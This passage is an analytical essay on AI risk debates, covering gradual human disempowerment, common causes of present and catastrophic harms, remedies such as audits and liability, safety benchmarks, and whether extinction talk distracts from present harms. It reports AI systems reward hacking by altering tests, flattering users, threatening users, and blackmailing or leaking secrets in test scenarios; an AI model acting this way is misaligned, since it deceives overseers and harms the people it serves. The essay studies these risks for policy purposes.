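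Davidson makes a similar point about culture. AI may produce most of the films, songs and political arguments, but people will choose between them. Davidson expects those who fall for harmful content to visibly do badly, and others to copy the people who do well. This assumes that people notice what harms them, and the evidence from Claude is mixed. Users gave poor ratings to conversations that had led them to do things they regretted, but users who had come to believe falsehoods were still satisfied. Culture also shapes what people want, so consumers may not be an independent check on the AI systems that entertain and advise them.

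The argument finds it hardest to explain why the people at the top would let AI take their power. Davidson sees no reason why a few dozen political leaders and company heads, with truthful AI advisers to warn them, would compete until they had all lost power. They could agree to stop. Defenders reply that leaders can keep formal power after losing real control. Britain still collects taxes in the name of its king, who has almost no say in how much it collects or how it spends the money. But English kings noticed they were losing power, and Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed. If AI took power from presidents in the same way, it would look much more like an ordinary takeover than a gradual loss of power.

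Voters in democracies could also direct the systems. If a large majority wanted people to stay in charge of courts or benefit offices, they could elect politicians who would pass a law requiring it. But they would need to know what was happening. In the Dutch scandal, the government repeatedly gave parliament incomplete, wrong or late information, and parliament had itself approved the harsh law. Good information may not be enough either, since governments have had excellent scientific advice on climate change for decades and have still done less than they say is necessary.

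*The many paths to permanent disempowerment* argues that humans could permanently lose power even if they learn to build AI systems that can be shut down and that mostly do what the people in charge of them want. Loss-of-control safeguards don't protect citizens who can't shut down a system their government is using against them. They also offer little protection to a company that fears bankruptcy if it switches off its AI while its competitors keep theirs running.

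Davidson guesses that, if developers solve the technical problem of making AI do what people want, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. But he also tried to make the best case for the opposite view, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In the scenario he describes, around twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms compete to sell AI that flatters its users and plays down the long-term risks. People who worry about this use less AI and fall behind, while the others adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. The conversations that Sharma and colleagues found are an early, small-scale example of the flattery, but there is no evidence yet for the rest of the scenario.

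Giving power to AI may also not leave people with less of it. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that most writing on the subject tries to show that AI could gain vast power and says little about why people would then have less. A patient with a good doctor has more power over their health, even though the doctor makes many of the decisions. Davidson thinks it could even be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AI that is wiser than people and on their side. The disagreement is about values as well as facts, because some people mainly want good decisions, while others want to take part in making them even if the results are somewhat worse. But both groups have reason to want a way to take the decisions back if the AI turns out to be less wise or less loyal than they thought.

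Finally, a gradual process should leave time to react. Davidson concludes that much of the work on the problem can wait until people understand it better and have more capable AI to help them. Jedlička thinks people will react, and criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that worsens disempowerment but none that slows it. New technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers whom AI threatens today are often highly skilled and may be better at organising. Responses will also differ between countries, partly because some protect workers more strongly, as the European Union does compared with the United States. Jedlička therefore expects conflict and several possible futures rather than one smooth decline.

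That makes a quiet and uniform loss of power less plausible, but resistance does not always succeed. The machine-breakers did not stop the machines, and later workers won better conditions largely because factories could not run without them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about what AI will be able to do, people will lose that advantage, and a government with automated police would have less reason to fear a revolt. Protests, strikes and elections would then be most effective while employers and states still need people, but at that stage most of the harm would not have appeared, so most people would not yet have a reason to protest.

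## Do present harms and loss of control share causes and remedies?

Measures against a slow loss of power have to be taken before most of the harm occurs, and people who doubt forecasts of that harm have little reason to support the measures. One answer is that many of them would also reduce harm today. If that is true, people can disagree about human extinction and still want companies and governments to take much the same measures.

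### Two common causes

In May 2023, more than 100 AI professors and a number of AI executives signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics objected that it distracted from harm AI was already doing. Brauner and Chan (2023), who had both helped write the statement and collect signatures, replied in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that present and future harms have common causes.

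One shared cause is that developers don't know how to build systems that reliably do what they intend. Brauner and Chan give the example of an algorithm meant to direct medical care to the patients who needed it most. It estimated need from how much each patient's care had cost. Less money had gone to Black patients in the past, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were.

Frontier models can fail in a similar way. Developers reward a model during training when its work scores well, so the model may learn to raise the score without doing the work, for instance by altering the test its program is supposed to pass. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Qi, Wright and colleagues consider it a plausible cause of the misbehaviour behind real cyberattacks by AI models. A hospital can replace cost with a better measure of illness, but Anthropic says reducing reward hacking gets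 harder as models advance.

The other cause is competition combined with little accountability. Brauner and Chan mention Microsoft, whose rushed Bing chatbot threatened and insulted users in 2023. Competitive pressure has also led several frontier developers to weaken their pledges to pause. Brauner and Chan also cite the Dutch benefits scandal, but a tax office has no competitors, so that case supports only the accountability part of the explanation.

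Neither cause explains misuse very well, since a slower, more careful industry could still sell voice-cloning software to fraudsters. Brauner and Chan accept that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction. They propose four remedies for both:

- democratic oversight of computing power and data, including government monitoring of who uses large amounts of computing power and for what
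- independent audits of AI developers
- human oversight of critical decisions, and no AI in especially dangerous roles such as lethal autonomous weapons
- less spending on making AI more capable, and more on safety and research into its effects on society

These remedies mainly suit harms that come from large developers and institutions. Watching big data centres won't reveal a romance scammer, who needs very little computing power.

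*The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Tokson, Arbel and Lin, 2024) adds the political argument that once a law requires the government to screen models for present harms, legislators can extend it to new dangers. In return, fear of catastrophe brings such laws support from people who would never campaign about privacy or discrimination. The same tests can also serve both purposes, because testers who try to provoke a model into abusive answers also learn how easily people can manipulate it and how much dangerous information it holds. The political argument is a reasonable prediction, but Tokson and colleagues don't test it.

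### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

A 2023 proposal would settle the dispute with the methods companies already use for their own risks. A chemical manufacturer may face both the risk of a spill next week and the risk that its carbon-intensive business has no future. Competent managers estimate how likely and how damaging each one is, rather than arguing about which is the real risk. They then decide whether to tolerate each one, reduce it, pass it on (for example to an insurer) or stop the activity that causes it. Someone who applied this approach to AI could take the possibility of extinction seriously and still decide to tolerate the risk for now.

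The method needs probabilities, and estimates of them can differ widely. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 10 expects 800 million deaths, while someone who puts it at 1 in 10 million expects 800. They can fill in the same form and still disagree as much as before. Some critics also object to the form itself because they think the choice of which risks to measure is political. But the exercise would at least show whether two people disagree about the likelihood of a harm, its size or the motives of those who warn about it.

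Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, ask for less. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights came about in this way. Such an agreement makes sense when a dispute is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent. Stix and Maas suggest four areas for it:

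- norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse
- international rules on military AI
- protection of public debate from AI-made disinformation
- protection of citizens from surveillance and manipulation

One person may worry about companies that manipulate their customers today, and another about a regime that uses AI to lock in its values for centuries. Both can support a law that restricts manipulative systems.

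Stix and Maas also cite three historical cases. Biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on standards for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Scientists who opposed missile defences stayed united on concrete goals and helped prepare the 1972 treaty that limited such defences. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and may have lost influence as a result. These cases make it plausible that unity made the difference, but three selected cases can't show that it did.

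Stix and Maas acknowledge that these agreements have weaknesses. An agreement may collapse when AI changes, since nobody has worked out how far it extends. It may also end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst outcome is an agreement on something vague, such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything. A certification scheme that lists the required tests is harder to evade.

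Researchers in AI safety and in AI ethics, the field concerned with present harms such as discrimination, have not worked together much so far. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 9.5% mixed the two fields' vocabularies. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one community, and 5% of the papers provided over 85% of the connections between the two. But sorting papers by keyword can separate two that address the same problem. The paper itself notes that "transparency" in ethics and "interpretability" in safety both concern how to understand what a model is doing. Individual researchers also cross over more than the collaboration figure suggests, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had used both vocabularies.

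Much safety research already deals with present systems. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers found by November 2023, most of them peer-reviewed. The problem these papers addressed most often was systems failing on messy or unusual data, followed by a lack of monitoring. The review probably overstates how typical this focus is, because its search terms included "robust", a standard word in engineering work on such failures, and because it left out the online forums where people who worry about extinction publish much of their work.

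### Can many small harms add up to a catastrophe?

Present harms might also matter to people concerned with human survival because they could themselves cause an existential catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk involves a single overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system wiping out humanity while pursuing a badly chosen goal. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms, which weaken society until a shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, where no single emission does much damage. Grey and Segerie have since adopted the distinction for risks that arise across society. Gradual disempowerment differs from accumulative risk because it needs no final shock.

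Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. One path through it has five links:

1. Fabricated content destroys people's trust in public information.
2. Attackers use AI to black out power grids on three continents at once.
3. The blackouts bring down financial markets and cause riots.
4. Distrust prevents a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.
5. Civilisation never recovers.

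There is strong evidence that AI makes fabrication easy, but no strong evidence that fabrication destroys trust in general. For instance, in the liar's dividend experiments, politicians' false denials did not reduce trust in the media.

AI clearly helps hackers break into computer networks, but the best-documented attacks have been espionage and theft. Blacking out power grids on three continents at once would be much harder than breaking into many companies one after another, because grids use different equipment and operators can often run parts of them by hand.

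Failures in power grids and markets do spread. In 2003, local faults grew into blackouts that affected tens of millions of people in North America and, a few weeks later, nearly all of Italy. Automated trading has also turned small disturbances into sudden crashes. But the power came back within days and the markets recovered, so these cases support the start of the third link better than its end.

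Covid-19 is the closest test of the fourth link. Kasirzadeh uses the pandemic to show how fast a local crisis can become a global one. Governments also cooperated badly, and many competed for masks and vaccines. The pandemic killed millions of people but did not cause a general collapse or a world war.

The final link has the least support. People built new civilisations after earlier ones collapsed. Kasirzadeh replies that modern societies depend on each other far more, so a collapse could spread worldwide. But that doesn't explain why the survivors could never rebuild.

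If each link had a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the whole chain would have about a 3% chance. These numbers are invented, and the true chance could be far lower. But this is only one of many paths, and the total risk is higher than the risk of any one of them. Kasirzadeh presents the scenario as a thought experiment and calls for computer simulations to test it. More recent papers have extended the idea without testing the chain. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) applies it to jobs and inequality. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies it to the daily use of chatbots and describes its own scenario as "not evidence".

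A government can act on part of the chain without believing in all of it. A power grid that operators can restart quickly helps after a storm, an ordinary cyberattack or an attack by an AI agent. However, Kasirzadeh thinks the two kinds of existential risk need different institutions. Decisive risk calls for central control of the most advanced AI, similar to the control of nuclear weapons. Accumulative risk calls for many separate bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do.

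### Six remedies compared

People who want to reduce AI risks often propose the same six measures, but each works well against some harms and hardly at all against others.

| Remedy | Misuse | Misinformation | Disempowerment | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Find gaps in filters | Measure how often a model is wrong | Can expose unfair decisions, but not the effects of years of reliance | Can find dangerous behaviour, but not rule it out |
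| Incident reporting | Spreads warnings, if victims notice the crime | Helps with serious errors; most are too small to report | Misses gradual losses | Prevents repeats of recoverable failures |
| Liability | Pushes developers to add protections; offenders are hard to find | Helps when an error causes a provable loss | Can compensate individuals, but not a whole society | Weakest for the largest harms |
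| Staged release | Gives defenders time to prepare | Little effect | Too short to show slow effects | Limits damage from a new product, but not from a model in internal use |
| Labels on AI-made content | Little effect, since criminals remove them | Help if publishers and platforms cooperate | Tell people when they are dealing with a machine | Almost no effect |
| Training models to refuse | Stops casual users better than skilled ones | Blocks requests for propaganda, but not honest mistakes | Little effect, since most requests are harmless | Little effect when nobody asked for the harmful step |

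Researchers have measured few of these effects, so most of the comparison rests on how each remedy works.

Audits come closest to a remedy for both present harms and loss of control, because an auditor can check the same model for bias, weak filters and signs of deception. But auditors can only find what their tests bring out. Anthropic has admitted that its pre-release audits gave no warning of the severe misbehaviour that later appeared in cyberattacks by its models. It has since added a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the rules, to see whether a model will break them.

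A single test score can also mislead an auditor. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a test in which models judge whether records of an AI agent's behaviour are safe or unsafe. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a program that answers "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 out of 1 on the test's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models in the study.

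Incident reporting needs a clear definition of an incident. The OECD's incident monitor, for example, has an entry, *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), that describes a laboratory experiment. Incident reporting can also miss accumulative harms. If a thousand people each rely a little too much on a chatbot, nobody will file a report, even if the combined effect is large. Surveys that follow the same people for years would track such harms better.

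Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to test carefully. Tokson and colleagues point to self-driving cars, where an injured person can often identify the accident and the manufacturer. But a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer's expected payment is at most $1 billion, so it would have a financial reason to take the risk for any profit above $1 billion. After extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Compulsory insurance could cover some of the unpaid damage from medium-sized disasters, if insurers were willing to offer it.

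Staged release and labels are narrower remedies. A staged release gives defenders a few months to fix software flaws, as with Mythos Preview, but that is too short to find out whether a chatbot weakens people's judgment. It also does little for open-weight models, because the first recipients can pass the parameters on. A label can help a voter recognise an invented scene in a campaign ad, but it doesn't spare the victim of a fake sexual image the humiliation. Labels also do little against persuasion, since people in the chatbot experiments changed their minds even when they knew they were talking to AI. If most AI content carried a label, people might also trust unlabelled fakes more.

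### Does refusing harmful requests make a model safe?

Companies often present refusal training as evidence that a model is safe in general. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes that researchers usually measure safety by whether a model refuses harmful questions. Refusal training makes a difference. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a test of how models respond to risky requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.89 and Mistral Large 0.17. Most models did somewhat worse in languages other than English, so people who use those languages are often less protected.

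Wang and colleagues found tentative evidence that this protection carries over only weakly to loss of control. They compared 19 models on AgentHarm, a test of whether an AI agent carries out harmful tasks on request, and adjusted for the models' general knowledge. Models that did well on it also tended to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training (a correlation of 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). But they were hardly more likely to avoid blackmail or leaking secrets in invented scenarios where nobody had asked for either (0.13). The difference is uncertain with so few models, but it would make sense if models can learn to refuse harmful requests without learning to behave well on innocent ones.

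Another hope is that models will become safer simply by becoming more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing* on dozens of models, all now far out of date. They scored each model's general ability using tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, then measured how those scores correlated with results on safety tests. A positive correlation means that more capable models did better on safety, and a negative one means that they did worse.

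| What the test measures | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety tests largely measured general ability. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its better scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called safetywashing. More capable models repeated fewer misconceptions, but they flattered users more and contained more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The weapons result is almost true by definition, because the test counts knowledge as a danger.

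Later studies give no reason to expect models to become safer automatically as they become more capable. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between how capable people judged models to be and how safely the models behaved. Wang and colleagues at first found that models with more general knowledge were more likely to blackmail or leak secrets (−0.44 across 21 models), but the correlation weakened to −0.16 when they extended the comparison to 40 models. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reanalyzed data from Ren and colleagues and found that, apart from the jailbreak tests, many of the tests whose scores don't correlate with ability don't correlate with each other either, so a model that does well on bias may still do poorly on flattery.

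A model's safety seems to depend heavily on its developer's choices. In the blackmail scenarios, Mistral Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%. Wang and colleagues also found that safety varied widely between developers, even among models with similar general knowledge. This supports Brauner and Chan's emphasis on accountability, because a company that can make a safer model may not do so unless somebody checks.

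### Where the remedies conflict

Monitoring for misuse can threaten privacy. To notice an attack that hackers have split into harmless-looking tasks, a developer has to connect a user's requests over days and perhaps across several accounts. Most of the users it monitors will be innocent. Suppose 1 in 100,000 conversations is part of an attack, and a monitor catches 99% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100 million conversations, it would correctly flag 990 and wrongly flag about a million. Staff would have to read many private conversations or ignore most of the alarms.

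Surveillance is also one of the harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario, and a government could demand records that a company had collected for safety. Companies can reduce this danger by having software do the first check, limiting what staff may read and deleting the rest quickly. Monitoring for loss of control conflicts less with privacy, especially inside a company, because the developer mainly needs to watch what its own AI agents do. Overseeing large amounts of computing power is also less intrusive, since few organisations use enough to train a frontier model.

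Restricting access to a model can also concentrate power. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, it also chose who could repair their software first, and most small firms had to wait. If a restricted model were far better than anything on sale, organisations with access could gain a large advantage over their competitors, and a government with access could gain one over its citizens. The central control Kasirzadeh suggests for decisive risk would strengthen whoever exercised it. Open-weight release spreads power more widely, but it can't be undone.

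Restrictions would be fairer with published criteria, a right of appeal, access for independent researchers and an end date that applies unless somebody justifies the restriction again. These rules work best when the restriction is temporary, as with software flaws that developers can fix. They are less convincing when the danger lasts, as it would with a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. An agreement of the kind Stix and Maas recommend could break down in such cases, because people who fear extinction and people who fear powerful companies may both support limits on dangerous models but disagree about who should be allowed to run them.

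## Does talk of human extinction draw attention away from present harms?

The distraction argument claims that talk of human extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms. If people who worry about present harms believe this, they and the people who fear extinction will find it hard to agree on anything. The claim is about cause and effect, so evidence could settle it, but for years people on both sides mostly asserted their answer.

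### Two open letters and an editorial

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 27,000 people had signed it by early May. The letter asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation, and whether machines should flood the public with propaganda or take over fulfilling jobs.

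The first source the letter cited was "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues, who wrote that paper, responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for AI-made media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wanted regulators to look at what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's data and concentrating power. Their complaint that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms goes too far, since it called for watermarks and developer liability. But it left out the artists whose work had become training data and the workers traumatised by filtering what the models produced.

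Other critics objected less to the list of risks than to how the letter described them. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* argued that misinformation, effects on work, and safety were real problems, but not in the way the letter implied.

The one-sentence statement on extinction followed in May, from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, said that the world was grappling with "immediate AI risks like malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment" and also had to confront a possible threat to human existence. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* added that different risks share solutions, and gave the example of legal liability for developers, an idea it took from the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. But the sentence that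 people signed and newspapers printed did not mention AI's present harms. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023), published the same day as the statement, criticised it for directing attention away from propaganda and bias.

In June, the Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries race to develop AI, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that talk of doomsday lets a small, homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

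Brauner and Chan replied to such criticism by pointing to shared causes. The philosopher Huw Price, who had signed the pause letter and co-founded a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, answered Nature in Price and Connelly (2023), *Nature and the Machines*, and then at greater length in Price (2024), *Big bang, low bar*. In the later paper, Price argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. Price treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everyone, so those who want to set the risk aside have to show that it is extremely small.

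One objection is that anyone could then block anything by inventing a big enough disaster. Price replies that experts' probabilities for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. That is a good reason not to dismiss the risk, but it doesn't show that talking about it has no side effects. A government can be right to prepare for a pandemic and still neglect road safety. Price also asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. Many do, and the dispute is about whether institutions manage to attend to both.

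### The argument returns in 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12, and critics responded quickly.

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, calls talk of existential risk a "highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms, whatever the executives believe. Lennard found its timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. But the timing is weak evidence of a plan. The news cycle started when an employee resigned and accused two AI companies of irresponsibility, which their executives are unlikely to have arranged, and Anthropic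 had already called for a slower pace in June. The opposition Lennard describes also grew during three years in which extinction was often in the news. It might have grown faster otherwise, but people were still paying attention to present harms.

The science writer Philip Ball is more willing to believe that the people giving the warnings are sincere. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he mainly blames journalists, who never asked how Hubinger arrived at the 10%. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he adds that the industry has long set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, agrees that constant attention to the end of the world has made things worse. But he defends Coxon against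 personal attacks and thinks the posts usefully revealed what people inside the companies believe.

In Mills (2026), *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, Wharton business school professor Ethan Mollick thinks people should obviously worry about an apocalypse, but fears that they will be unable to talk about anything else, including how to use AI to support workers rather than replace them. The interview is a small example, since the first question in the published version was about existential risk even though Mollick had written a practical guide to AI.

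### The argument in premises

Most of these critics state the distraction argument in a sentence or two. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed it from articles and interviews so that each part could be checked:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects:
   - It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
   - Technology executives dominate debates on AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
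   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
   - Political leaders concentrate their bills on possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harm AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from dealing with that harm.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but Swoboda and colleagues think neither has much support. One co-author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter and so has a stake in the answer. The others work at universities. Readers can check most of the paper's evidence themselves, and it is uneven.

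On hype, they accept that investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion. But they argue, plausibly, that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, because it could have caused both the investment and the fear. They add that some of the new money could pay for work on present harms, though they don't show that much of it did.

They reply that academics, politicians and campaigners signed the 2023 statement as well as executives, and that powerful industries dominate policy debates anyway, as tobacco and energy companies did while playing down the risks of their products. They also argue that warnings of extinction strengthen the case for regulation, which a company seeking self-regulation would not want.

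Swoboda and colleagues' case is weakest on whether companies steer discussion towards the future. They mention that Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to keep employees from reporting safety risks. But a company can apologise for one product and silence its staff while its leaders give speeches about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues accept that companies could distract people somewhat by talking only about systems that don't exist yet and playing down current harms, but they think this would be risky because frightened voters tend to want more regulation now.

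On legislation, they cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed bills against deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. That evidence is now dated, because a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which focuses on catastrophic risk. Congress also made it a crime in 2025 to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, so lawmakers in the United States acted on both kinds of risk that year.

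Swoboda and colleagues doubt the second premise because attention isn't a fixed quantity. Someone who starts reading about AI because of extinction may go on to read about fraud. They concede that "some" distraction is possible, since certain measures address only one kind of risk. For instance, removing biased and abusive text from training data may help with present harms but do little against a system that escapes its operators. Their conclusion that the argument is "largely unsupported" is fair given the evidence they had, though the argument could still be true.

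### What extinction headlines do to readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich, is the best direct test. It reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. The researchers preregistered the experiments, publishing their hypotheses beforehand so that they could not quietly report only those the results supported.

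Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others saw five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the three sets would differ in content rather than tone.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated how likely AI was to cause "or be capable of causing" each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this might mix up likelihood and impact, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. The third study used all three measures.

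In the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. This was true even of those who had just read about threats to humanity. Participants rated the potential impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they took human extinction literally. Perhaps a scale that ends at 10 leaves too little room to rate extinction above discrimination or job losses.

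The table compares people who saw the existential headlines with the control group. The adjusted p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses the researchers tested. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Difference in points | Adjusted p-value |
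|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
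| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. If they had also distracted people from immediate harm, the last seven figures should be negative, but six are positive, although only one of those is significant. The exception is a drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which just missed significance but deserves some weight as the largest effect on immediate harms in the table. The larger Study 3 did not repeat it. The Study 3 results are compatible with a drop of about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, but a much larger one is unlikely.

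The experiment measured the effect of reading five headlines once. Someone who hears about extinction every day for a month might react differently, and in 2024 few people had heard employees of a leading AI company predict it on television. Participants also didn't have to choose between risks, since they could rate both extinction and fraud a 9.

The control group also differs from real life, where people who don't read a story about extinction usually read something else, possibly a story about AI fraud. If an editor replaces the fraud story with the extinction story, readers learn less about fraud, even if the extinction story doesn't change their opinion of it. Comparing readers of extinction headlines with people who read none can't detect this loss.

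### Legislatures, funders and newsrooms

Unlike survey participants, institutions have to divide limited resources between risks. If a parliamentary committee has time for ten hearings on AI a year and holds eight on extinction, only two are left for discrimination, even if all its members are very worried about both. A foundation has the same problem with its budget, and a newspaper with its front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human-like, makes the same distinction between individuals and institutions. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but regards the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators as an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms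 less visible.

Swoboda and colleagues take much of their evidence on institutions from a 2023 review of policy, funding and search interest. Its author works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about extinction, but the review also reports findings that don't favor their side.

The review treats President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as the main test in policy. The order covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, which suggests that fear of extinction had not crowded out present harms that year. Joy Buolamwini, a prominent critic of biased AI, called it "quite comprehensive". At Britain's AI Safety Summit a few days later, by contrast, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to extinction, and one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international processes suited present harms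 better. That is reasonable if those processes are working, but it would not help people whose national governments were doing nothing. President Trump later revoked Biden's order, so its wide scope is weak evidence about American policy today.

Funding for work on present harms did not stop either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, about $110,000 a year, and in August 2023 it awarded the group a new grant worth about $440,000 a year. Ford's support for the research institute that Gebru founded rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over what period. However, foundations plan grants months ahead, so money awarded in August may reflect decisions made before the May statement. These figures also can't show how funders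 responded to the warnings of 2026.

Evidence from Google searches is more mixed. Searches for most present harms, and for the people who campaign about them, stayed level or rose after the spring of 2023. The review then estimated how searches about extinction affected other searches, allowing for general interest in AI. Most effects were too small to distinguish from zero. More searches about extinction were associated with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and somewhat fewer about copyright. The review calls this weak evidence, because other events could have affected both kinds of search. If the effect on copyright is real, talk of extinction may draw attention away from some present harms and towards others, which an average across all of them would hide.

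Newer figures cover news coverage. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and found 16,312 that reported negative effects of AI. An article could fall into several categories:

| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political manipulation | 50.6% |
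| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as relying too much on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual images made without consent | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk appeared in about one article in 14, which suggests that it did not dominate the news. But it appeared almost four times as often as AI's energy use, water use and other environmental effects, so campaigners against data centres have more reason to complain about this coverage than campaigners on jobs.

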